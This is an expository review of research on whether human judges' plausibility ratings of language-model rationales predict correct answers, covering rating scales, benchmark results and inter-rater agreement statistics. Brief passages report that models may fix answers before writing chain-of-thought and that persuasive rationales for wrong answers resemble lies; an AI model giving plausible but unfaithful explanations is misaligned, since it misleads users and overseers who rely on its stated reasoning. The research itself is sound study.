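# Does a Plausible Rationale Mean a Correct Answer? Human Ratings of the Explanations Language Models Give

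## What it means for a rationale to be plausible and an answer to be correct

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Many models can answer a question and briefly explain their answer. For example, a model asked "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" can answer "none" and explain that Thomas Edison invented the lightbulb and was not a linguist. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* to introduce self-rationalization, in which one model produces both the answer and the explanation. The explanation is called the rationale, and together with the answer it forms a rationale-answer pair.

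A reader can judge how well a rationale supports an answer without knowing the correct answer. If answers with highly rated rationales tend to be correct, the reader, or a program that approximates the reader's judgement, could use the ratings to spot wrong answers.

Older explanation methods mostly highlighted words in the input, which works poorly when the reasoning depends on something the input leaves out. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The right option is "have fun", but no words in the question connect hamburgers to fun. A free-text rationale can supply the missing step: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." But the step it supplies may be false, or may have had nothing to do with how the model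 reached its answer.

### Answer first or rationale first

A model writes one word after another, so either the answer or the rationale has to come first. Let x stand for the input, a for the answer and r for the rationale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as sampling steps, which in this notation are:

- Answer first ("predict-then-explain"): draw a from p(a | x), then draw r from p(r | x, a).
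- Rationale first ("explain-then-predict"): draw r from p(r | x), then draw a from p(a | x, r).

Here p(a | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and the other terms are defined similarly. A self-rationalizing model has a single joint distribution, p(a, r | x), which either product can express by the chain rule of probability. The orders differ in whether the model has already fixed the answer or the rationale when it writes the other.

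Marasović and colleagues trained their models to write the answer, then the word "because", then the explanation. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, note that a rationale written after the answer has no influence on it, at least under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next word. Explanations in the prompt's worked examples can still improve accuracy. On a set of synthetic reading questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% when the examples had no explanations, 81.1% when explanations followed the answers and 86.9% when they preceded them. The rise from 72.0% to 81.1% cannot come from the model's own rationale for each question, because the model wrote it after answering.

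When the rationale comes first, the model predicts its answer from text that includes the rationale, so the rationale may shape the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, uses this order. The answer depends most closely on the rationale in a pipeline of two networks, where the second receives the rationale but not the original input. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built early answer-first and pipeline systems for classifying pairs of sentences. Their answer-first network labelled 83.96% of the test pairs correctly, and the better of their two pipelines labelled 81.71% correctly, even though its second network received only the rationale.

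A rationale written before the answer can influence it, but does not necessarily do so. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe this problem in systems where one component selects words from the input and a second predicts an answer from those words. Although such systems are presented as selecting and then predicting, the first component may already have predicted an answer and selected words that lead the second to it. Something similar can happen in generated reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could usually read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning, though less well on logical deduction. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes do the same for decisions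 about whether to call an external tool.

### The couch and the bed

Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, give an example that shows the difference between most of the terms used in this subject. Danny, a human, needed to catch a flight but stayed too long in an object that humans relax in. Where might he have been? The options are bathroom, couch, airport, homes and bed. Their model answered "couch". Its rationale was "Couch is an object made for humans to relax in", followed by a sentence concluding that Danny might have been there. The dataset counts "bed" as the right answer.

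An answer is correct if it matches the gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as right. "Couch" does not match, so it is as incorrect as "bathroom" would have been. This lack of partial credit matters for commonsense questions, where the gold label is often just the most likely of several likely options. Marasović and colleagues normally made their judges pick the right answer before rating any explanation. They dropped this step for the dataset that contains Danny's question because they could not teach crowdworkers well enough to tell the most likely option from the other likely ones.

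Plausibility is how well a human judge thinks the rationale justifies the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how convincingly the rationale supports the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Chen and colleagues call the couch rationale plausible by that standard, because couches are for relaxing and the answer should be something to relax in. But a bed fits the same description, so the rationale would work just as well with "bed" in place of "couch". It supports the chosen option without giving any reason to prefer it to the closest alternative.

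Some authors use "plausibility" more loosely. For Sun, it covers whether an explanation appears understandable and coherent as well as convincing, so a fluent paragraph that fails to support the answer could still do fairly well on the first two. The narrower sense, whether the rationale justifies the given answer, is what matters for predicting correctness. In that sense, nobody can rate a rationale without seeing the input and the answer. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

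Three other properties are easy to confuse with plausibility.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, using the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. A reader can't tell from the couch rationale alone whether it is faithful. The model may have chosen "couch" because of the word "relax" or because of an accidental pattern in its training data, and it could have written the same rationale either way.

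A rationale is factual if what it states is true or supported by the input. It is consistent if a human reader would judge that the answer follows from it. Ye and Durrett give an example of each property failing. The first question is how many chapters an artist's best-known manga has. The model's rationale gave the figure as 64, and its answer was 64, but in the input that number belongs to a different title, so the answer follows from a false rationale. The second question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The rationale correctly copied the birth years from the input, 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, but the model answered Atzerodt even though those years make Johnson older.

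Ye and Durrett remark that their notion of consistency resembles plausibility. The two overlap, but they can differ when a rationale rests on a false premise. A judge who notices the error in the manga rationale will probably not find it convincing, but one who skips the source passage may well be convinced. Unlike factuality, plausibility ratings therefore depend partly on what the judge knows or checks.

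The couch rationale passes on factuality, consistency and plausibility, and the answer is still wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal for explanations. They argue that people who consult a model want to understand its decision process, whereas persuading them that the decision is right may serve the model and not the user. When the answer is wrong, a rationale optimized to persuade is closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake. This is a strong reason to be careful about training models for high plausibility ratings, but it doesn't settle whether the ratings are informative about correctness.

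### Four cases and a hypothesis

A rationale can be plausible or not, and an answer correct or not, which gives four cases. Three of the examples in the table below come from models. The fourth, a correct answer with a poor rationale, comes from the dataset in *Does It Make Sense?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2019), which pairs each nonsensical sentence with one good reason why it makes no sense and two decoys. Under the dataset's guidelines, the decoys were supposed to be true in themselves and use the same key words as the sentence.

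| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale plausible | "I drove my computer to the gas station" is the nonsensical sentence, because you can't drive a computer. | Danny was on the couch, because humans relax on couches. |
| Rationale not plausible | "He put an elephant into the fridge" is the nonsensical sentence, because an elephant cannot eat a fridge. | Atzerodt was older than Johnson, because the birth years are 1835 and 1808. |

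The more pairs fall into the top left and bottom right cells, the more useful ratings are for finding wrong answers. The couch example is in the top right cell, which is dangerous because a reader who trusts the rationale accepts a wrong answer. The elephant example shows the opposite error, where a reader who distrusts the rationale rejects a correct one.

Chen and colleagues expected few cases in the top right cell. They reasoned that a wrong answer should be much harder to justify than a right one, since the rationale has to depart slightly from common sense and still offer a sound reason. On this reasoning, if judges find a rationale plausible, the answer is probably correct. Their own test on four tasks suggested the same.

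Even if wrong answers are harder to justify than correct ones, an answer with a plausible rationale can still be more likely wrong than right. How likely it is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and judges find 60% of the rationales for its correct answers plausible but only 30% of those for its wrong answers. The judges then find 12 rationales for correct answers plausible and 24 for wrong ones, so two thirds of the plausible rationales accompany wrong answers.

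The first step is also less secure than it looks. It is convincing when the wrong options are absurd, since "bathroom" is hard to defend as an object for relaxing in, but it is much weaker when a distractor (test designers' term for a wrong option) shares the property the question asks about.

Some earlier work built the hypothesis into its scoring, so it could not test it. Marasović and colleagues showed judges only explanations of correctly answered questions, and their automatic metric gave zero to any explanation of a wrong answer. They followed an earlier benchmark whose creators expected an explanation to be false whenever the answer was. The couch rationale is a counterexample because nothing in it is false. Measuring how often such cases occur requires showing judges rationales for both right and wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues did.

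### The four tasks

That study used FEB, the Few Explanations Benchmark, which Marasović and colleagues assembled from four existing English-language datasets with explanations by human authors. "Few" refers to the training data: a model learns each task from 48 examples. The tasks are:

- ComVE asks which of two sentences is more nonsensical, as with driving a car or a computer to the gas station. It derives from the dataset by Wang and colleagues, on which people chose correctly 99.1% of the time.
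- SBIC asks whether a social media post is offensive. One post in the data mocks women's intelligence, and the rationale for the label "offensive" is that the post implies women are stupid.
- E-SNLI asks whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). That a woman in a black mesh skirt is playing the guitar entails that a woman is wearing black, and the rationale points to the skirt.
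- ECQA asks commonsense questions with five options, including the one about Danny. Another asks for a place with a bench nestled in trees, where the answer is "state park" and the rationale is that public gardens generally have benches and plenty of trees.

Random guessing would score 50% on ComVE and SBIC, 33.3% on E-SNLI and 20% on ECQA.

The model rationales imitate the human ones, so how each dataset's explanations were produced affects what judges later see. In SBIC, every inoffensive post has the same explanation, a stock sentence saying that the post implies nothing offensive. A model can learn that sentence easily, and it fits the label "not offensive" whatever the post contains. ECQA originally included explanations that supported the right option and others that refuted the wrong ones. Marasović and colleagues kept only the supporting ones, because only these explain why an input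 has its label. A model trained on them practises arguing for one option but not ruling out the others, and the rationale for "couch" likewise supports its answer without ruling out the alternatives.

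## How human judges rate a rationale on a graded scale

Researchers often measure plausibility by showing people a rationale and asking, "Does the explanation justify the answer?" People choose between "no", "weak no", "weak yes" and "yes". Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, used these options to rate explanations of answers about images. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, adopted them for a benchmark of such explanations. FEB then applied the scale to text tasks, and Chen and colleagues used it to test whether plausible rationales accompany correct answers.

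In Chen and colleagues' study, a judge saw a description of the task, the question, and the model's answer and rationale. For the question about Danny's flight, the judge would have read the answer "couch" and the rationale that humans relax on couches. The judge would then have rated how well the rationale supported that answer, so someone who thought Danny was in bed could still choose "yes".

Researchers also use such scales to rate answers, and they call the result plausibility too. In *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022) had judges rate explanations on the four-point scale, but for one task the judges also rated how likely the answer was, using the same four options. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), judges rate the answer from "Impossible" to "Very Likely", with or without a rationale beside it. An answer's rating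 is close to the judge's own guess about whether the answer is right, so it is probably related to correctness, which is less obvious for ratings of the rationale.

### Turning ratings into a score

For FEB, Marasović and colleagues code "no" as 0, "weak no" as 1/3, "weak yes" as 2/3 and "yes" as 1. They average the three judges' values for each rationale, then average over all rationales and report the result out of 100. Chen and colleagues code the same options as 1, 2, 3 and 4, average over judges, and count a rationale as plausible if its mean is above 2.5.

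Suppose three judges rate the couch rationale. The first is satisfied and says "yes". The other two notice that it would fit "bed" equally well and say "weak no".

| Judge | Rating | Coded 0 to 1 | Coded 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 1 | 4 |
| Second | weak no | 1/3 | 2 |
| Third | weak no | 1/3 | 2 |
| Mean | | 0.56 | 2.67 |

The two codings are equivalent. A score of p on the first corresponds to a score of c = 1 + 3p on the second, and the means convert the same way. The cut-off of 2.5 on the second therefore corresponds to 0.5 on the first, the midpoint of the scale. The couch rationale is above the cut-off, so it counts as plausible.

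A rationale rated "yes" by one judge and "weak no" by the other two counts as plausible, even though most judges leaned towards "no". Two ratings of "weak yes" and one "no" average 2.33, so that rationale counts as not plausible even though most judges leaned in its favour. With three judges, the cut-off and a majority vote disagree only for these two combinations.

Both verdicts depend on the four options being equally far apart, which their wording doesn't guarantee. If judges treat "weak yes" as only slightly less than "yes", and "weak no" as only slightly better than "no", then 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 might be more accurate values. The couch rationale would then average 0.47 and fall below the midpoint, and the other example would average 0.53 and rise above it. Unanimous ratings of "yes" or "no" are unaffected. Rationales that are reasonable but incomplete, like the one for "couch", probably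 get more weak ratings, so their averages depend more on the values chosen.

The cut-off also discards the degree of plausibility. A rationale with three "yes" ratings has a mean of 4 but counts the same as the couch rationale, which has a mean of 2.67. If answers with unanimously approved rationales were correct much more often than answers with borderline ones, a split into plausible and implausible would not show it.

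Averaging only helps if several people rate the same item. In FEB, three crowdworkers rated each rationale. Chen and colleagues used three graduate students as judges and drew 350 rationale-answer pairs at random for each task. They report agreement on 100 overlapping examples, but don't state how many judges rated each of the others. If a pair had only one judge, the cut-off separates "weak yes" and "yes" from the two negative options.

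### Which answer the judge sees

Kayser and colleagues collected explanation ratings only for correct answers because they expected explanations of wrong ones to be false, and FEB did the same. This restriction makes sense for comparing how well models explain their answers, since it keeps wrong answers from distorting the ratings.

However, ratings of correct answers alone can't show whether plausibility predicts correctness. In the earlier example with 100 questions, a study restricted to correct answers would show only that judges found 60% of their rationales plausible. The result would be the same if the share for wrong answers were 60% or 90% instead of 30%. But at 60%, a plausible rationale would be no evidence of correctness, and at 90%, it would be evidence against it.

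In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, each question with its gold label and had it explain that label. Judges then rated how well the explanation justified that label, regardless of what GPT-3 would have answered by itself.

They did this because, when they acted as judges in pilot studies, they found it hard to avoid bias against an explanation if they disagreed with the predicted answer. Rating explanations only for correctly answered questions would remove this problem, but they thought it might overestimate the quality of a model's explanations, because those questions are not a representative sample. Even gold labels caused some disagreement, since some of the commonsense questions have several correct or very similar options. The researchers therefore told judges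 to pretend that the gold label was correct, and hid the other options from them.

Every explanation in this design supports a correct answer, so again there are no ratings of explanations for wrong answers. The researchers separately collected GPT-3's own answers, and compared explanations for the questions it got right with explanations for those it got wrong. GPT-3 got about half of the commonsense questions right, and explanations in both groups had an average acceptability of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. So GPT-3 could justify a correct answer about equally well whether or not it would have chosen that answer.

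Hiding the options may also make weak rationales harder to detect, because a judge who sees "couch" but not "bed" may not notice that the rationale fits both.

Chen and colleagues showed judges the model's own answer, right or wrong. Only this one of the three designs can test whether plausible rationales tend to accompany correct answers, because judges rate rationales for both correct and incorrect answers from the same model. But it also reintroduces the bias that Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to avoid. Judges who think an answer is wrong may mark down a reasonable rationale for it, which would make the link between plausibility and correctness look stronger than it is.

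### Checks in the FEB ratings

Marasović and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 for each batch of ten items. Judges first had to select the correct label themselves, and they couldn't submit their ratings if they got it wrong. This was meant to ensure that they understood the task. The ECQA ratings lack this check because crowdworkers struggled to pick the correct label for that dataset.

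Other researchers have made the first step less strict. Kayser and colleagues let judges submit a batch if at least 80% of their answers were right. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, let judges submit any answers and later excluded the items they had answered incorrectly. They argued that blocking a submission hints at the correct answers, so some ratings may come from people who didn't understand the question.

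Any such step works best when every answer shown to judges is correct, as in FEB. In a study that included wrong answers, judges would learn from this step which answers were wrong just before they rated the rationales.

As a second check in FEB, judges rated a human-written rationale from the dataset alongside the model's. This gave them an example of a good rationale for comparison and gave the researchers a measure of the dataset's quality. It also made the model's score partly relative, since a rationale that looks adequate alone may look thin next to a better one. Chen and colleagues mention no such reference in their study, so a score of 0.5 in FEB and a score of 2.5 in their study may not represent the same quality, even though they fall at the same point on their scales.

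Marasović and colleagues had judges rate each model separately so that a strong model's rationales wouldn't lower a weaker model's scores. For each model and task, they took 360 correctly answered questions, six from each of 60 different splits of the data into training and test questions. On the tasks with fixed labels, they sampled each label equally often, which matters because some labels are much easier to explain than others.

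### Asking about each quality separately

A single rating doesn't show what was wrong with a rationale, so Plüster and colleagues asked judges who chose "no" or "weak no" to give a reason. Across three image tasks, judges faulted the model's explanations more often for insufficient justification of the answer (17.3% of explanations) than for describing the image incorrectly (10.8%) or being confusing (3.4%). *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a rubric for grading explanations, applies plausibility to the evidence an explanation offers, so a grader can mark down a justification for implausible evidence.

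Wiegreffe and colleagues had three judges rate each explanation on seven attributes. Judges first saw the explanation without the question and rated whether it was true and whether it was grammatical. They could also say that they needed more information to judge its truth. The researchers called an explanation general if judges did not need more information. Judges then saw the question and the gold label, and rated whether the explanation added new information, whether that information was relevant to justifying the answer, and whether there was enough of it. Finally, they gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

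The researchers then computed how closely each of the other six attributes tracked acceptability. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if one set has no tendency to rise or fall as the other rises.

| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 |
| Generality | 0.25 |
| Support for the label | 0.22 |
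| Factuality | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 |
| New information | 0.05 |

All six correlations are statistically significant but weak. Even grammar accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the acceptability rankings (the squared correlation is about 0.10). Support for the label, the attribute closest to plausibility in the narrow sense, correlates with acceptability less strongly than grammar does. Asking judges for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an explanation is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether it justifies the answer.

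The exact order of the attributes deserves less weight. The correlations pool 250 explanations from each of five sources, and differences between the sources probably explain part of the pattern. In one source, a crowdsourced dataset called CoS-E, many explanations are ungrammatical and judges found most of them unacceptable, which would raise the correlation for grammar. ECQA's human-written explanations lower the correlation for new information. Judges thought they added much more information than GPT-3's explanations of the commonsense questions (averages of 0.6 and 0.1) but found them less acceptable (0.1 and 0.5). Many of the ECQA explanations argue against the wrong options, which the judges couldn't see, and the researchers acknowledge that hiding the options may have hurt their ratings. The researchers also collected acceptability ratings in a separate run, and if different people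 answered the two sets of questions, disagreement between them would have lowered all six correlations.

### How high the ratings are

In 2022 results on FEB, rationales from UnifiedQA-3B, a question-answering model with about 3 billion parameters, had an average plausibility of 43.4 out of 100, and those from GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 50.6. Both scores cover only questions the model answered correctly. Human-written rationales averaged 76.3. A "weak no" is worth 33.3 and a "weak yes" 66.7, so both models' averages fell between the two.

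The table below gives the results by task, with each model's accuracy for comparison. On E-SNLI, the smaller model is T5-3B, a close relative of UnifiedQA.

| Task | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: plausibility | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: plausibility | Human-written: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 89.0 | 33.4 | 74.0 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| E-SNLI | 87.4 | 41.6 | 65.4 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
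| ECQA | 65.9 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 45.1 | 70.9 |

The high scores on SBIC come mostly from the stock sentence for inoffensive posts. UnifiedQA-3B's rationales scored 94.6 on those posts and only 33.8 on offensive ones. On E-SNLI, both models' rationales for "entailment" scored 27.1, well below their rationales for the other two labels. Even human-written rationales for entailment scored only 63.5, which Marasović and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of explaining why one sentence follows from another.

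The smaller model was more accurate than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, but its rationales were less plausible on all four. So a model with more plausible rationales is not necessarily more accurate. Palaskar and colleagues found a similar mismatch on questions about photographs. One of their models answered 86.3% correctly and another 74.7%, but the models' explanations scored 75.9 and 75.8. These comparisons are between models and use only explanations of correct answers, so they don't show whether a single model's rationales tend to be more plausible when its answers are correct.

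By the end of 2022, some models' explanations were already rated about as highly as human-written ones on some tasks. For the task of judging whether a sentence fits an image, explanations from the model built by Plüster and colleagues scored 85.7 on the same four-point scale, and human-written explanations scored 85.0. On questions about photographs, the scores were 89.5 for the model and 89.9 for humans. On questions about film scenes, the model scored much lower than humans, at 68.9 against 87.6.

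More recent ratings are higher still, though on a different scale. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), judges rated 80 explanations of answers to commonsense and science questions, from 1 for "implausible" to 3 for "highly plausible". The explanations came from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Judges saw each one with the answer the model had selected. The average rating was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 after training meant to make their explanations more self-consistent.

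An average of 2.92 on a three-point scale means that at least 92% of the ratings were the top mark. Unless at least 92% of the original models' answers were correct, some of those top marks went to explanations of wrong answers. When nearly every explanation gets the same mark, the ratings are of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. A finer scale or stricter judges might reveal more differences between the explanations.

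*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) attributes the high plausibility of models' explanations partly to how researchers measure plausibility. Among other criticisms, it says that evaluations ignore the judges' expertise, even though a doctor and a layperson may look for different things in a medical explanation. Expertise matters less for questions about couches and beds than for questions where a layperson can't easily spot a false premise.

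Human ratings also take a lot of time and money, Sun notes, so researchers often collect them for a small subset of explanations as a quality check. That can be enough to confirm that explanations remain readable after a change to the model. But if only a few of 80 explanations get a low rating, that is too few to tell whether low ratings go with wrong answers.

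## How agreement between judges is measured and reported

Before relying on ratings, researchers usually check how much the judges agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of judges who give an item the same rating. In the earlier example, one judge rated the couch rationale "yes" and two rated it "weak no". Only one of the three pairs of judges agrees, so raw agreement on this rationale is one third. Averaging over all the rationales gives the raw agreement for the whole study.

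Two judges can agree on most rationales by chance alone. If each says "yes" to 90% of rationales at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) describes how this weakness of raw agreement led to coefficients that correct for chance.

### Three ways of correcting for chance

Studies of rationales mostly use three such coefficients. Two of them, Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa, have the same form. If A is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then:

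κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It is negative if they agree less often than that, but according to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

The two kappas differ in how they define C, and Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

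- Fleiss' kappa: C = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ², where each p is the share of all ratings in the study that fall into one of the k categories.
- Randolph's kappa: C = 1/k.
- Krippendorff's alpha: α = 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and E is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data.

Fleiss' kappa assumes that a judge who guesses would choose each option as often as the judges in the study did. It requires the same number of ratings for every item, but the ratings can come from different people, which suits crowdsourcing.

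Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing judge would choose every option equally often. For a given rate of agreement, kappa therefore depends only on the number of options, however often judges choose each one. Judges who agree 60% of the time get a kappa of 0.20 on a scale with two options and 0.47 on a scale with four, even if nobody ever chooses two of the four.

Neither kappa accounts for the order of a graded scale. Both count "yes" against "weak yes" as a complete mismatch, just like "yes" against "no". With alpha, the researcher chooses how to measure differences. Nominal differences are 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, so they also ignore order. Interval differences use the numerical codes, so on the scale from 1 to 4, the squared difference is 9 between "yes" and "no" and 1 between "yes" and "weak yes". Ordinal differences depend on how many ratings lie between the two options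 when all the ratings are ranked. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing.

The choice of how to measure differences between ratings can change alpha noticeably. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which four observers rate a dozen items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 with nominal differences, 0.815 with ordinal ones and 0.849 with interval ones. It rises because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. If the observers had mostly disagreed by several points, taking account of order could have lowered alpha.

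A simpler example by Krippendorff shows how the three coefficients differ. Two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Of their 20 ratings, 14 are in one category and 6 in the other. Fleiss' kappa for these ratings is 0.05, alpha is 0.10 and Randolph's kappa is 0.20.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that Fleiss' kappa and nominal alpha are normally closer than this because they differ only in a correction for small samples, which hardly matters once there are hundreds of ratings. The gap between Randolph's kappa and the other two doesn't shrink with more data. Since p₁² + … + pₖ² is never smaller than 1/k, Fleiss' kappa is never higher than Randolph's for the same ratings.

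### The published figures

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three student judges on 100 shared examples, using Randolph's kappa. The coefficient can be turned back into raw agreement by rearranging the formula:

A = κ + (1 − κ)/k

To use this, we need to know k. The judges chose from four options, but the researchers later split the rationales into plausible and not plausible, and the paper doesn't state whether they computed kappa on four categories or two. The table covers both cases.

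| Task | Randolph's kappa | Raw agreement if k = 4 | Raw agreement if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 0.60 | 70% | 80% |
| SBIC | 0.56 | 67% | 78% |
| E-SNLI | 0.36 | 52% | 68% |
| ECQA | 0.49 | 62% | 75% |

If there were four categories, two judges gave the same rating to an E-SNLI rationale only about half the time. This could still be fairly good agreement if most mismatches were between "yes" and "weak yes", but Randolph's kappa can't show whether they were. If there were two categories, every mismatch was about whether the rationale was plausible at all. Raw agreement of 68% would then mean the three judges were unanimous on 52% of the rationales and split two to one on the rest.

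Even with 100 examples for each task, sampling error alone could shift each kappa by about 0.1 in either direction, so small differences between tasks, such as the one between ComVE and SBIC, could be due to chance.

Marasović and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement for FEB. The table below shows the results for rationales from their largest fine-tuned models, from GPT-3 and from people.

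| Source of the rationales | ComVE | SBIC | E-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Human-written | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

All the figures for whole tasks except ECQA are between 0.41 and 0.8, which researchers conventionally call "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. (For human-written ECQA rationales, the paper's text gives 0.34 instead of 0.45.) Marasović and colleagues call the ECQA figures the most concerning and leave the reasons to future work.

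The kappa of 0.12 for GPT-3's rationales is very low. With four options, chance agreement (C) is at least 0.25, so the judges' raw agreement was at least 34%, with the exact figure depending on how often they used each option. The estimate of the rationales' average plausibility is still fairly precise, with a standard error of 1.4 points out of 100, because random differences largely cancel out over many rationales. But predicting which answers are correct requires dependable scores for individual rationales, and such a low kappa suggests that these scores were not dependable.

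Wiegreffe and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha. They had three judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the acceptability of thousands of GPT-3's explanations, in order to train a program to filter out the bad ones. Alpha was 0.32 for the training and validation data on commonsense questions and 0.40 for the test data. For the sentence pairs in SNLI, the dataset behind E-SNLI, it was between 0.47 and 0.51. (A footnote gives 0.39 for all the SNLI verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

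They also report how many explanations got zero, one, two or three favourable votes, so raw agreement can be calculated. In the training data for commonsense questions, the judges were unanimous on 2,228 of 4,500 explanations, and pairs of judges agreed 66% of the time. For SNLI, they were unanimous on 3,074 of 4,500, and pairs agreed 79% of the time. Randolph's kappa, calculated from the same votes, is 0.33 for commonsense questions and 0.58 for SNLI. The choice of coefficient barely matters for commonsense questions, where the votes were split almost evenly, but it matters more for SNLI, where 69% of the votes were unfavourable.

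### Why the figures are hard to compare

Chen and colleagues' judges had a kappa of 0.49 on ECQA, and Wiegreffe and colleagues' judges had an alpha of 0.32 to 0.40 on commonsense questions. These figures don't show that Chen and colleagues' judges agreed more, because the studies used different coefficients and asked judges different questions, and one may have used four categories and the other two.

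Raw agreement sometimes allows a limited comparison between studies. On E-SNLI, Fleiss' kappa for the 3B model's rationales in FEB is 0.62, which corresponds to raw agreement of at least 71% with four categories and at least 81% with two. Chen and colleagues' judges agreed at most 68% of the time, so the FEB judges agreed more often with either number of categories. However, the FEB judges saw only rationales for correct answers, had to find the right label themselves first, and had a human-written rationale for comparison. Any of these differences could have made agreement easier.

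Agreement also depends on which rationales the researchers include. For GPT-3's rationales about offensive posts in SBIC, Fleiss' kappa is 0.34. Adding the inoffensive posts, which have a stock sentence as their rationale, raises it to 0.53. The overall figure can rise in this way even if the judges are no better at assessing the difficult rationales.

Finally, researchers can raise agreement by selecting judges. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the ratings of judges who worked unreasonably fast or whose removal substantially improved alpha. They had already revised their rating form several times to get agreement as high as they could. Their agreement figures may therefore be higher than an unselected group of judges would produce.

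### When nearly every rating is the same

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had three judges assess the grammar of 250 of GPT-3's explanations of commonsense questions. The average rating was 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the judges thought nearly every explanation was grammatical. Alpha was nonetheless −0.01, a value that usually indicates agreement no better than chance.

The average rating can be close to 1 even when alpha is close to zero. Suppose that 744 of the 750 ratings (three for each of the 250 explanations) were "yes", and that the six "no" ratings went to six different explanations. The average would round to 1.0, and two judges rating the same explanation would agree 98.4% of the time. But two ratings drawn at random from all 750 would also agree 98.4% of the time. The judges would agree no more often than expected by chance, so alpha would round to −0.01.

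Randolph's kappa for the same votes would be 0.97, because it sets chance agreement at 50%. It reflects the judges' agreement that GPT-3's grammar is good, while alpha reflects their complete lack of agreement about which explanations are the exceptions. When ratings are this one-sided, a few votes determine alpha, which would have been 1 if the same six "no" ratings had come from three judges rating just two explanations.

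An agreement coefficient can be high even when nearly all the ratings are the same. In FEB, judges approved of nearly all the 3B model's rationales for inoffensive posts, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.81. They must have largely agreed about which few rationales were bad.

The effect was less extreme when Wiegreffe and colleagues' judges rated whether an explanation supports the answer, the question closest to plausibility. For the human-written ECQA explanations, the average was 0.7 on the same scale from −1 to 1, so about 85% of the ratings were favourable. Alpha was 0.03, which corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 75%. The judges hardly agreed on which explanations were unsupportive, although a reader who saw only the 75% might think the ratings could identify them.

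### What disagreement does to a measured link

If judges make random errors, a real link between plausibility and correctness looks weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. R₁ is the reliability of the plausibility ratings, and R₂ is the reliability of the correctness scores. If the gold labels contain no errors, R₂ is 1.

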